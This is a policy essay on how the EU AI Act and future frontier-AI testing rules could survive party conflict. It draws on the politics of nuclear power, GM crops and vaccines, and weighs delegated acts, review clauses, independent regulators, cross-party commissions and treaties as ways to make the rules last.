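Legislators protected one part of the AI Act from deadlock. The Commission can change the training-compute threshold for systemic risk, now 10<sup>25</sup> operations, through a delegated act, which updates a law's technical details. The change takes effect unless 361 members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments object, normally within three months, so it goes through if both bodies are too divided to reach those majorities.

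This power covers the threshold and some other details, but not the duties of developers. The Act granted it for five years from August 2024, and the grant renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments object at least three months before it ends. That deadline falls around the start of May 2029, a few weeks before the European election, which would suit a party that wanted to campaign against AI rules.

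### Is party conflict harmful?

Many people who work on AI safety want to keep it out of party politics. They fear that voters would judge expert findings by which politician repeated them, and that companies would stop preparing for rules the next government might scrap. Two of the older disputes support these fears. Austrian Freedom Party voters came to see Covid as less dangerous after their party changed its message. Germany's nuclear policy reversals in 2010 and 2011 devalued energy companies' plans and investments, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion in total.

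Reactor inspection and vaccine licensing continued through the party fights over nuclear phase-outs and vaccine mandates. Compulsory tests for frontier models are more like inspection and licensing than like a phase-out or a mandate. A ban on superintelligence would be more exposed to party conflict than these tests.

One argument for party conflict is accountability. For decades, French voters who disliked nuclear power had no realistic way to vote against it, because the governing parties agreed on it. If every large party says it supports safe AI, voters can't punish any of them for neglecting it. Conflict also draws attention to decisions that lobbyists would otherwise shape out of sight.

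A party divide can also give rules defenders. The German Greens spent 40 years defending the demand that had brought them into parliament. The AI Liability Directive had too few defenders to prevent its withdrawal, but without them few people would remember the proposal. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc.

A rule can have defenders without a party divide, as the GM rules did for two decades. Organic farmers had money at stake, which helps people stay interested after news coverage fades. AI safety has no such group yet. The most likely candidates are businesses that suffer from AI-assisted cyberattacks, insurers that would have to pay for a disaster, and firms paid to test models.

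On this record, party conflict damages trust in expertise on questions that touch people's own lives, such as whether to take a vaccine, but does much less harm to technical inspection. Whether conflict protects rules depends on what the opposition wants. An opposition strengthens a law when it accuses ministers of enforcing it too weakly, and Britain's Conservatives could easily take that line on frontier AI. If the opposition promises to abolish the law, companies have a reason to delay complying.

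### Designs meant to survive a change of majority

An independent regulator is the most obvious protection against quiet weakening of AI rules. The EU's AI Office isn't independent, because it is part of the Commission, which can move its staff and change its priorities. Data protection authorities have stronger independence because the EU treaties require it. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early, but the ruling came more than two years after the commissioner had lost the job.

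Governments can still reject an independent regulator's conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority assessed the GM maize that Austria and Hungary had banned, but in 2009 most governments voted to keep the bans. An AI regulator that only gave advice would probably be overruled in a party fight too. It would need the power to require tests and stop a release.

Review clauses are meant to keep a law up to date. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. If parties broadly agree by then, legislators can use the review to close gaps. If they don't, it will give opponents a fixed date to attack the law, about two months after the European election. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, would be much riskier, because deadlock would then end the law. The rule for changing the 10<sup>25</sup>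 threshold is a better model, since updates take effect unless a majority blocks them. Legislators could extend it to the list of tests that developers must run.

A cross-party commission can settle details that parties would otherwise fight over. In 2016 a German commission with co-chairs from the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens agreed unanimously on how power companies should pay for nuclear waste. The following year the companies paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and later governments have had little reason to undo it. But the commission began work after the parties had stopped arguing about the nuclear phase-out. A commission on frontier AI would have the best chance of success if it started before party leaders took sides, as it could in Britain now.

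Treaties are the hardest rules for a single majority to escape. EU law has to respect the international agreements the EU joins, so if a treaty required compulsory AI tests, a party that wanted to drop them would first have to get the EU out of the treaty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

Treaties are also hard to update. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from them. The International Atomic Energy Agency agreed a model for stronger inspections in 1997, but each country had to accept it separately, and some still haven't. An AI treaty with the same weakness would be out of date within a year or two. Its drafters could avoid that by setting the goals in the treaty and letting a technical body revise the tests.

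That would give foreign experts a lasting say over what European companies may release. Most members to the right of the EPP would probably resist this, since they did not support even the Council of Europe's milder treaty.
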